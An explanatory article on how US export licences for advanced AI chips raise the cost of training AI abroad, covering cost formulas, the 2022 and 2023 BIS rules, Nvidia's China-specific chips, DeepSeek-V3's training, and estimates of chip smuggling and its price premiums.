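# How export licences for advanced chips change the cost of training AI abroad

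## What a training run costs and how a licence changes it

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer, place or use abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has required one to ship the most powerful AI chips to China and a changing set of other countries. These chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and administers the licences. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them.

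In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues for keeping the controls and describes their goal as preserving an American lead by making it hard for China to acquire the very large numbers of chips that leading models need. The controls raise costs for developers abroad, whose chips may be slower, more expensive, scarcer or delayed. A licensing decision can cause any one of these problems without the others. How much each matters depends on what makes up the cost of a training run.

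An AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers. In training, computers feed the model examples, mostly text, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust the numbers to make later predictions more accurate. They repeat this until the developer stops. Each step takes a known number of multiplications and additions, so a developer can estimate the total before starting. People can also compare runs by their totals. McGuire estimates that the total for the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months.

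### The cost formula

Developers count training runs in chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. Two lines of arithmetic then give the bill:

Cost of the run = chip-hours × hourly cost of one chip

Chip-hours = operations needed ÷ (the chip's peak operations per hour × the share of that peak achieved)

A training run always achieves well below 100% of its chips' peak speed. A chip spends part of every hour waiting for data from its own memory or for results from other chips, and large clusters lose further time to breakdowns. The waiting has become harder to avoid. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's top chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

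For a developer that owns its chips, the hourly cost has four main parts: the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, the network that links the chips, electricity, and the cost of capital. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses a similar method, multiplying chip-hours by a depreciated hardware cost, then adding 23% for networking and the cost of energy. Its figures cover the final training run but not the experiments that come before it.

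Suppose a chip with its share of the server costs 30,000 dollars and works for four years. Networking adds 23%, bringing the outlay to 36,900 dollars, or about 1.05 dollars an hour over four years. If the chip, its server and the cooling draw 1.3 kilowatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 10 cents an hour. Capital at 10% a year, on a balance that averages half the outlay, adds another 21 cents. The total is 1.36 dollars an hour before buildings, staff and idle time. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the working life is the most contested. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for assuming six years. A six-year life would cut the hourly hardware cost by about 35 cents.

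A licence fee or a smuggler's markup raises the price of the chip but not the cost of the network or the electricity. If the 30,000-dollar chip cost a quarter more, the hourly cost would rise by 19%, from 1.36 dollars to about 1.62.

Developers that rent chips pay a single hourly rate that covers everything, including the owner's margin. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* uses rental rates as a simpler but less representative check on its main method. By that check, the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.1. Costs rose more slowly than the number of operations, mainly because a dollar bought more computing each year, an improvement that licensing interferes with.

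### A worked example

Suppose a training run takes 5×10^25 operations. That was very large by 2024 standards but is well short of the largest runs of 2026. It is five times the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Suppose also that the run uses chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and that it achieves an assumed 35% of that peak.

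Each chip then delivers about 346 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.25×10^18 an hour. A run of 5×10^25 operations therefore takes about 40 million chip-hours. At an assumed rate of 2 dollars an hour, it costs about 80 million dollars, and 20,000 chips finish it in 84 days.

The cost of a run is proportional to the chip-hours it needs and the hourly rate. At 50% of peak the run needs 28 million chip-hours, and at 25% it needs 56 million, so good engineering can halve the cost on the same chips. The hourly rate also varies with the measure used. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The example run would cost about $110 million at the first rate and $141 million at the second.

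The lower of the two is the better guide for a big buyer. Contracts of six months or more make up most of the rental market by value, and SemiAnalysis notes that posted prices often change only after contract prices do. Its survey put one-year H100 contracts at 1.70 dollars an hour in October 2025 and 2.35 dollars in March 2026. At those rates, the example would cost 68 million and 94 million dollars. SemiAnalysis sells such data and arranges some rentals itself, so it has a stake in the market, but the October index is consistent with its survey. The assumed 2 dollars is therefore on the low side for late 2026. It still works for comparing two buyers, because that comparison depends on the ratio of their costs.

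Rental rates can also change a lot with no licence involved. The price history on the page for SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at 6.62 dollars an hour in the second half of 2023 and 2.80 in March 2026. The same 40 million chip-hours would have cost 265 million dollars at the earlier rate, 2.4 times as much as at the later one. The prices of AI services are not much help in tracking these changes. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported at the end of November that the prices of chip rentals and AI tokens, the units of text AI companies bill for, had moved in opposite directions during the year.

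### The cost multiple

The cost multiple separates the effect of a licence from the state of the market. It is the cost of a training run for a restricted buyer divided by the cost of the same run for an unrestricted buyer using the best chip on sale. A multiple of 1 means the restriction adds nothing to the cost.

Suppose the H100 were the best chip on sale and a licensing rule limited a buyer to a chip half as fast. The buyer needs 80 million hours on the slower chip. If it rents for 1.50 dollars an hour, the run costs 120 million dollars, 1.5 times the cost on H100s. If it rents for 1 dollar, the two costs are equal on paper. But twice as many chips need more network, power and floor space, and they tend to achieve a smaller share of their peak speed because more of them must exchange results.

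Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that a recent change in US rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled buyers from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios translate directly into chip-hours, but the difference in cost also depends on the price of each chip.

Market rates give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The B200, a chip from the generation after the H100, has a peak speed of about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 2.5 times the H100's. It rented for $3.68 an hour on the SemiAnalysis index in April 2026, 1.3 times the H100's rate the month before. If both chips achieved the same share of their peak speed, a buyer limited to H100s would pay about 1.9 times as much as a buyer of B200s for the same amount of computation. That estimate is probably too high, because SemiAnalysis observed in the spring that H100s could still provide the most computing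 power per dollar for training, while the newest machines were suited to running large finished models.

A fixed restriction becomes more expensive over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices doubled about every five years. Since speed doubled every 1.43 years, speed per dollar doubled about every two years. For a buyer limited to one chip model, the cost multiple would also double about every two years, unless that chip's price fell at the same rate. Before late 2025, most of the market expected H100 rents to fall this way as newer chips arrived, but they rose.

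### Fewer chips, longer runs

A limit on the number of chips works differently. The operations are the same and so is the speed of each chip, hence the chip-hours do not change. Only the calendar does. For the example run:

| Chips available | Length of the run | Cost at 2 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 84 days | 80 million dollars |
| 10,000 | 167 days | 80 million dollars |
| 5,000 | 334 days | 80 million dollars |
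| 2,000 | 2.3 years | 80 million dollars |
| 1,000 | 4.6 years | 80 million dollars |

The cost multiple is 1 in every row, but nobody would choose the bottom two, partly because chips keep getting faster. Suppose a run would take T years on today's chips, and chip speed goes on doubling every 1.43 years. A developer who waits t years and then starts on the same number of new chips finishes after t + T × 2^(−t/1.43) years. Waiting can shorten the total if T is greater than 1.43 ÷ ln 2, which is about 2.1 years. With 1,000 chips, a developer who starts today finishes in 4.6 years, while one who waits about 20 months and then starts on new chips finishes in 3.7 years, including the wait. New chips also cost more, so for a developer with a fixed budget the break-even T is nearer three years.

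This reasoning assumes that the developer can buy the new chips when they appear, which a licensing rule may prevent. A restricted developer has a different reason not to start. If the largest runs keep growing 4.2 times a year, they will be about 27 times larger after the 2.3 years that a run on 2,000 chips takes. A model that was competitive in size when training began would be far behind by the end, and the developer could not have used those chips for anything else in the meantime. A tight enough cap therefore rules out a run without raising its price.

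### How a US licence requirement works

Whether a sale needs a US export licence depends on the item and its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled goods, software and technology in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers the servers and boards that contain them. For AI chips, the main destinations subject to the requirement are in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since 2023 the requirement has also applied to sales to companies headquartered in those countries, so a sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as a sale to its parent does.

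Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates this by multiplying the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster, and without it a seller could make the same chip look twice as powerful by quoting its 8-bit speed. Under BIS's October 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

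The same chip can exceed the two limits by very different amounts. McGuire writes that the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, has nine times more processing power than the rules permit, which fits the 1,600 limit. The chip has 3.3 times the processing power allowed under the 4,800 limit.

The rules also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory that depends on American equipment. Practically every advanced chip meets that description, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Sellers therefore cannot avoid the licence by shipping from a third country, and the US government can bar foreign factories from making advanced AI chips to Chinese designs. As a result, McGuire notes, Chinese companies must rely on factories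 inside China, which are less advanced and have far less capacity.

A licence requirement can block sales or allow them, depending on the review policy, the standard officials use to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, and few companies bother to apply. McGuire describes the October 2022 controls simply as a ban on chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, and for most Chinese buyers the presumption made them one. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way, and can attach conditions on quantity, security or reporting. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the technical thresholds. For example, the H200 stayed on the control list when Washington moved its sale to China from a presumption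 of denial to case-by-case review.

End-use controls require a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, such as work on certain supercomputers in China. They apply even if the item is too weak for the control list or is going to a country that would otherwise need no licence. A seller needs the licence if it knows of the restricted use, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The Entity List is a related control that requires a licence for sales to the companies it names.

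The licensing procedure also adds costs through delay and uncertainty. BIS shares applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can object. The regulations allow 90 days for a decision or a referral to the President, but exclude several kinds of delay, such as time the government spends seeking assurances from another country. BIS may also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A developer planning a data centre has to sign contracts for land and electricity long before it can be sure of getting the chips.

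### Six ways to reprice a run

Licensing can act on each term of the cost formula, and on the calendar.

With worse chips, a run needs more chip-hours, as happened with the slower models that Nvidia made for China after 2022 and as happens when developers turn to Chinese-made chips. A fee raises the price of each licensed chip, as with the revenue share that Washington sought in 2025 on the H20, a cut-down chip for China, and the later tariff on the H200. Buyers of unlicensed chips pay smugglers a premium, which shaped prices inside China from 2022 to 2024. A cap on quantity lengthens the run or rules it out, whether the cap applies to a whole country, as in the American plan of January 2025, or to one model of chip, as in the volume limit on the H200. Delay and uncertainty leave money and buildings idle, as happened to the Gulf states while they negotiated for licences in 2025. At the present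 growth of training runs, a six-month wait puts a developer one doubling behind. A developer that moves the run to another country replaces buying chips with remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, and takes on the rent and risk of the host country. US rules left Chinese companies free to do this when McGuire wrote, and BIS aimed its remote access rule of November 2026 at the practice.

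## 2020 to 2023: performance limits and slower chips for China

### The belief that old chips cost too much

The American controls rest partly on the belief that, without the newest chips, a developer will find large training runs too expensive to attempt. *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) made this case in detail two and a half years before the first chip rule. It was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its argument starts with electricity. A chip with smaller transistors does the same work on less power, and an AI chip runs day and night for years, so the power bill of an old chip soon exceeds any saving on its price.

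Khan and Mann estimated in *AI Chips*, CSET's summary of their report, that training a leading model could take a month and cost 100 million dollars. Older AI chips would raise both the time and the cost at least tenfold, to ten months and a billion dollars or more. Khan and Mann concluded that developing the most advanced systems without the best chips was "virtually impossible".

Their calculation prices a chip on successive generations of manufacturing technology, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean smaller transistors. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, an article reposted from the technology site TechSpot, gives the model's estimates of TSMC's 2020 prices. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips.

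| Generation (first year of mass production) | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm (2015) | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm (2017) | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm (2018) | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm (2020) | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

The last column is the wafer price divided by the chip price. It suggests that the model holds the number of transistors fixed, so an older version of the chip takes up more silicon. Even so, the 16 nm version costs only 1.4 times as much to make as the 5 nm one. Because manufacturing costs differ so little, the argument depends heavily on electricity costs.

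CSET's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, assumes a three-year chip life for the tenfold advantage and defines "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm or smaller. The tenfold penalty therefore applies to factories using technology from before about 2015. The gap between neighbouring generations is slight. The 7 nm chip in the table is five dollars cheaper than the 5 nm one, and according to TechSpot, the 5 nm chip uses 30% less power at the same speed.

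*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) disputed CSET's estimates of factory prices. CSET had assumed that TSMC's investment lost 25.29% of its value each year, but TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten. CSET had also applied the same profit margin to every generation of chips. Jones, whose company sells rival cost models, judged the estimates too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by a factor of ten. Correcting them would make old chips more expensive and new ones cheaper, which strengthens Khan and Mann's argument.

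A bigger problem is that AI developers do not pay factory prices. The 5 nm chip in the model costs 238 dollars when it leaves TSMC, whereas *Beyond Release* (2025) puts an H100 at about 25,000 dollars. At that price, electricity is a small part of the total cost. In the earlier example of an owned chip, it came to 10 cents out of 1.36 dollars an hour. A chip that had the same price and did the same work but used ten times the electricity would cost 2.26 dollars an hour, or 1.7 times as much.

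Old chips also provide less computation for their price, which raises the cost of training more than their higher power use does. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016. The P100 is a 16 nm chip, so it still counts as state of the art by CSET's definition. A developer limited to it would still face a cost penalty of the size that Khan and Mann predicted, due as much to chip design as to power use. The first American rules left Chinese buyers with access to much newer chips than the P100.

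### October 2022: speed and links together

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first AI chip rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to track its citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to obtain the chips or develop AI further for such uses.

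The rule created entries 3A090 and 4A090 on the control list and required a licence to send the items they cover to China, with a presumption of denial. Licences for supplies to chip factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country were reviewed case by case instead, which did not help Chinese AI developers. In January 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to Macau because it was concerned that buyers there would pass the chips on to the mainland.

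An ordinary AI chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. Its processing performance, on the measure BIS later named TPP, had to be 4,800 or more, and it had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The 600-gigabyte figure counts traffic in both directions over all of the chip's connections, according to *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a client note from the law firm Covington.

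A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, so a fast gaming card that exchanges data slowly is poorly suited to it. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, which left gaming cards unrestricted. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip until the H100 arrived in 2022, was almost exactly at the limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and links that ran at 600 gigabytes a second.

### The A800 and H800

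The rule covered only chips that met both a processing threshold and a connection-speed threshold, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either. It was selling the A800 in China by November 2022, and the H800 followed in 2023. These chips had the same TPP as the A100 and H100 respectively, but Nvidia slowed NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server. Its speed fell from 600 gigabytes a second on the A100 and 900 on the H100 to 400 on both new chips. Getting under the processing limit instead would have required cutting the H100's processing speed by 70%.

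In the cost formula, this change lowers the share of peak speed achieved and leaves the peak itself unchanged. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many, and at every step each chip must wait for results from others. Suppose an H100 computes for 100 milliseconds and then waits 20 milliseconds for data to arrive over NVLink. On an H800 the same data takes 45 milliseconds, so the step grows from 120 to 145 milliseconds and the run needs 21% more chip-hours. At the same hourly rate, the example run would cost about 97 million dollars instead of 80 million.

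The size of that penalty depends on whether the chip has to stand idle. If it can compute one thing while it receives data for another, the slower link delays training only when sending takes longer than computing. Chinese developers therefore had a strong reason to rewrite their training software, and one of them published the results.

### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as the leading American models of the time in the company's own tests. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to 57 days of continuous use of all the chips. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning of its behaviour took 5,000. DeepSeek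 estimated the total cost at 5.576 million dollars, assuming a rent of 2 dollars per chip-hour.

The chip-hours are consistent with an independent estimate, though some observers doubted the figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to the model's published design and estimated 2.9×10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate was lower, at 2.9 million dollars, mostly because it used a lower hourly price.

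By that estimate, DeepSeek's chips performed 2.9×10^24 operations in 2.788 million chip-hours. That is 289 trillion useful operations a second per chip, or 29% of the H800's 16-bit peak. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each parameter in use, where parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It gives a total of 3.3×10^24 operations and a share of 33%. Both shares are close to the 35% assumed for H100s in the earlier example.

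*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on unrestricted H100s, 11 times as many as V3 took on H800s. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, which is also 11 times as many. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so model design accounts for nearly all of the gap, and an hour on an H800 did about as much training as an hour on an H100.

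### How DeepSeek worked around the links

DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between servers to reach the right experts. Communication took about as long as computation. A chip that did one after the other would have stood idle half the time, and the training run would have needed twice the chip-hours.

DeepSeek's main remedy was a scheduling method called DualPipe. It splits each piece of work into computing and sending parts, then runs two pieces together so that one computes while the other sends. It also feeds data into the chain of chips from both ends, which shortens the idle time at the start and finish. DeepSeek reported that nearly all communication then took place while the chips were computing.

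DeepSeek also routed data to suit the two kinds of link between its chips. Chips in different servers communicated over InfiniBand, a standard data-centre network, at 50 gigabytes a second. Chips in the same server used NVLink, which DeepSeek lists at 160 gigabytes a second, apparently a working speed in one direction. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crossed InfiniBand once for each of those servers, and NVLink then carried it to the right chips inside.

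DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could keep up even if each token were sent to 13 experts, and V3 sent each token to eight. NVLink, which Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market, therefore had capacity to spare. The tighter limit was InfiniBand, which the American rule did not restrict. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's InfiniBand connections as running at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, a speed also common in H100 clusters.

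DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several chips share each large multiplication and swap partial results many times per step. This would have used NVLink more heavily. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to fit the model onto its chips without tensor parallelism.

The remaining gain came mainly from lower-precision arithmetic and had little to do with links. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones. Less precise numbers can spoil training, so the engineers scaled the values in small groups and moved partial sums to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run. The use of 8-bit numbers makes the comparison with Llama less clear, because Meta trained in 16-bit. V3's training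 ran at only about 15 to 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak speed, and some of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic may have offset losses elsewhere.

The workaround used chip capacity as well as engineers' time. Chips of this class have 132 processor blocks, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to manage the traffic.

### What the 5.576 million dollars leaves out

DeepSeek stated that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. For example, it leaves out the 8-bit trials, in which the two test models each trained on about a trillion tokens. It also leaves out salaries.

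The rent is also notional, and a developer has to obtain a cluster before using it for 57 days. At the earlier example's 36,900 dollars per chip, including server and network, 2,048 chips cost about 76 million dollars.

DeepSeek-V3's training run was also small. At V3's pace, the example run would take 42 to 48 million H800-hours and cost 85 to 96 million dollars at the same rent, or 1.1 to 1.2 times the H100 figure. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips it would last about two and a half years. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) contrasts the company's cluster with those of Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and ByteDance, which have tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". For a developer as capable as DeepSeek, slower links added little to the cost of a run, and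 the number of chips it could get mattered far more.

### October 2023: performance density and the H20

By the time V3 appeared, American companies needed a licence to sell the H800 to China. BIS released a second rule in October 2023, and its chip provisions took effect on 17 November, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The rule applied to new sales, not to chips already in China, so DeepSeek could still train on H800s a year later.

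The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link speed test, so the 4,800 TPP limit now applied regardless of a chip's link speed. This change alone brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The bureau also added a lower limit of 1,600 TPP for chips with a performance density (TPP per square millimetre) of 5.92 or more.

A company can get around a limit on total performance by joining many small chips that each stay under it. The law firm Wiley's note *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes the density test as a way to stop such workarounds. A small chip made with advanced technology has low total performance but high performance density.

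BIS also set a lower range, covering chips with a TPP of roughly 2,400 to 4,800 at moderate density, or a lower TPP at somewhat higher density. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping these chips to Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so the agency could require a licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below all of these limits. It has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP would have entered the notification band. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia restored NVLink to 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

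| Chip | TPP | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 stayed free of a licence requirement until 2025.

### The example run on H20s

The H20's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 148 trillion operations a second, and the H100's peak is 6.7 times as high. If both chips run at 35% of peak, the example run needs 268 million chip-hours on H20s, compared with 40 million on H100s.

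The H20's lower price made up for only part of this. Press reports at its launch in early 2024 put it at 12,000 to 15,000 dollars. The earlier example added 5,000 dollars for a share of the server to the H100's price of 25,000, for a total of 30,000. Adding the same amount to the H20's price gives a total of 17,000 to 20,000 dollars. The H20 also draws less power, about 400 watts compared with 700. With the same assumptions about networking, capital and a four-year life, an H20 costs 78 to 90 cents an hour to own, compared with 1.36 dollars for an H100.

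| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for the example run | 40 million | 268 million |
| Cost on owned chips | 55 million dollars | 210 to 240 million dollars |
| Length of the run on 20,000 chips | 84 days | about 560 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 84 days | 20,000 | 134,000 |
| Cost of buying those chips, with servers and network | 740 million dollars | 2.8 to 3.3 billion dollars |

The cost multiple is about 4, much higher than the H800's. A developer who accepts the longer run on 20,000 chips also falls behind, because the largest training runs grow about ninefold in 560 days at the rate McGuire estimates.

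The H20 may do better in practice. It has more memory speed for each operation than the H100, so it should spend less time waiting for its memory. If it reached 50% of its peak while the H100 stayed at 35%, the cost would fall to between 145 and 170 million dollars and the multiple to about 3. But a cluster of 134,000 chips has far more traffic to manage and more breakdowns than one of 20,000, which would push the cost up. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a slightly smaller gap in processing power. It rates the H200, which matches the H100 on this measure, at almost six times the H20.

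Smaller runs were still feasible on H20s. A run the size of V3, with the same efficiency, would take about 19 million H20-hours, or 78 days on 10,000 chips, and cost 14 to 17 million dollars on owned chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Chinese laboratories had already trained leading models on H20s and other chips that needed no licence, and takes this as evidence that better software can overcome limits on hardware. The paper also finds that major Chinese firms were still obtaining controlled chips, which makes it harder to know how much of the progress came from software. A successful run on H20s shows only that a run of that size was possible. A company with enough money can absorb a cost multiple of 3 or 4 on a run that costs a few million dollars, but the same multiple is harder to absorb on a run that costs 500 million.

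### Buyers outside China

The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries. Some were in Group D:5 and already faced other American restrictions, while the United States lists others as national security or missile technology concerns. They included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. JD Supra's legal summary, *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, lists the extension among the measures against circumvention. BIS was more worried about chips being sent on to China than about what these countries might train themselves.

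The rule's effect on a buyer depended on the review policy. For D:5 countries and Macau, BIS presumed denial. For a developer in Macau, as in mainland China, the H20 was therefore the only powerful American data-centre chip available. Developers in Russia or Iran could not freely buy even the H20, because wider American restrictions on those countries already covered it. For the other newly listed countries, BIS generally presumed approval, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in a D:5 country or Macau. A Saudi or Emirati company could still buy the H100 at the normal price, so its cost multiple, in principle, stayed at 1.

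After the rule took effect, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi could no longer count on a delivery date. It had previously ordered chips as a company in Frankfurt did, but now its supplier had to apply to Washington for a licence and wait. H100s were scarce at the time, and sellers had plenty of customers whose orders needed no licence. If an application took the full 90 days that the regulations allow, the largest training runs elsewhere would have grown by about 40% in the meantime.

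## 2022 to 2024: smuggled chips and rental prices inside China

A cloud company in Abu Dhabi could wait for its licence, but a developer in Shenzhen that wanted H100s had no realistic prospect of getting one. The developer could train on the weaker chips that Nvidia was still free to sell, or pay someone willing to break American law to supply H100s. Reselling controlled chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so a fairly open market developed where reporters could ask about prices.

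### What the premium pays for

The buyer of a smuggled chip pays for the chip and for the intermediary's risk of losing the goods or going to prison. As an illustration, assume an intermediary loses one shipment in ten and wants a 20% return on the money spent. An H100 that costs the intermediary $30,000, including its share of a server, must then sell for $30,000 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or $40,000.

The buyer also loses the warranty. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that Nvidia told Reuters it gives no service or support for diverted systems. This loss raises the hourly cost, not the purchase price. If a chip that should last four years fails after three because it can't be repaired, the hourly cost in the earlier example rises from $1.36 to $1.72, a larger increase than a 25% markup on the chip would cause.

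The most a buyer will pay for a smuggled H100 depends on the cost of using H20s instead. The example run cost 210 to 240 million dollars on owned H20s. Smuggled H100s would match that cost if each one, with its share of a server, sold for about 140,000 to 165,000 dollars, roughly five times the legal price. Between 40,000 dollars and that ceiling, the price depends on how many chips smugglers bring in.

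### How many chips reached China

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, and possibly a few thousand, would enter China that year (CNAS 2023). It gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 would enter in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), a CNAS working paper, raised the 2024 figure to about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

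The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases instead of counting confirmed ones. They split two smuggling routes into factors, such as the number of vendors and how many chips each sold in a year, and took plausible values for each factor from press reports. They then weighted the routes by probability and combined them.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites in late 2024 and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers on one forum who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives about 98,000 chips, but this is weak confirmation because some listings were probably fake and two brokers can advertise the same machines. They use the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed.

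Epoch AI later put the 2024 figure at 169,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 66,000 to 440,000. Half of its model uses the vendor arithmetic from Grunewald and Fist, so some agreement with their estimate is expected. The other half starts from indictments and press reports of chips that left legitimate supply chains, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. Epoch AI's plausible detection rates run from 10% to 80%, which accounts for most of the uncertainty. Through the end of 2025, the two halves gave medians of 700,000 and 530,000 H100-equivalents (quantities of mixed chips converted into H100s by computing speed).

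The middle estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips. If all of them had been H100s, split evenly among seven data centres, each data centre could have finished the example run in 84 days. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China added that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. The rest included about a million H20s.

### What buyers paid in 2023 and 2024

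The earliest premiums were partly due to an ordinary shortage. A planner at a large Chinese technology company said in August 2023 that the company had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices that year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained*, which draws on two articles in the Chinese press. The company's purchases included A800s and H800s, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China, so the premium on those chips cannot have been payment for a smuggler's risk.

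A year later the markup on single chips had shrunk. H100s sold in Shenzhen's electronics market for $23,000 to $30,000, compared with an official price of $20,000 to $23,000, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. At the midpoints, the premium was about a quarter.

Bulk orders cost more. One Chinese company ordered servers containing 2,400 H100s for 120 million dollars, or 50,000 dollars a chip, about 1.7 times the 30,000 assumed in the earlier example. Epoch AI lists another case in which 4,800 chips had a manufacturer's value of 180 million dollars and a resale value of 230 million, a markup of 28%. In a third case, about 2,000 chips worth 50 million dollars sold for 103 million. The 50 million matches the price of chips without servers, so if the buyer received complete servers, the true markup was below the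 apparent 100%.

Grunewald and Fist concluded that smuggled chips were "not substantially more expensive" than legal ones. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate that just three cases earned smugglers more than twice the $55 million BIS spent on enforcement in 2024. A premium of 25% to 70% fits most of the evidence better.

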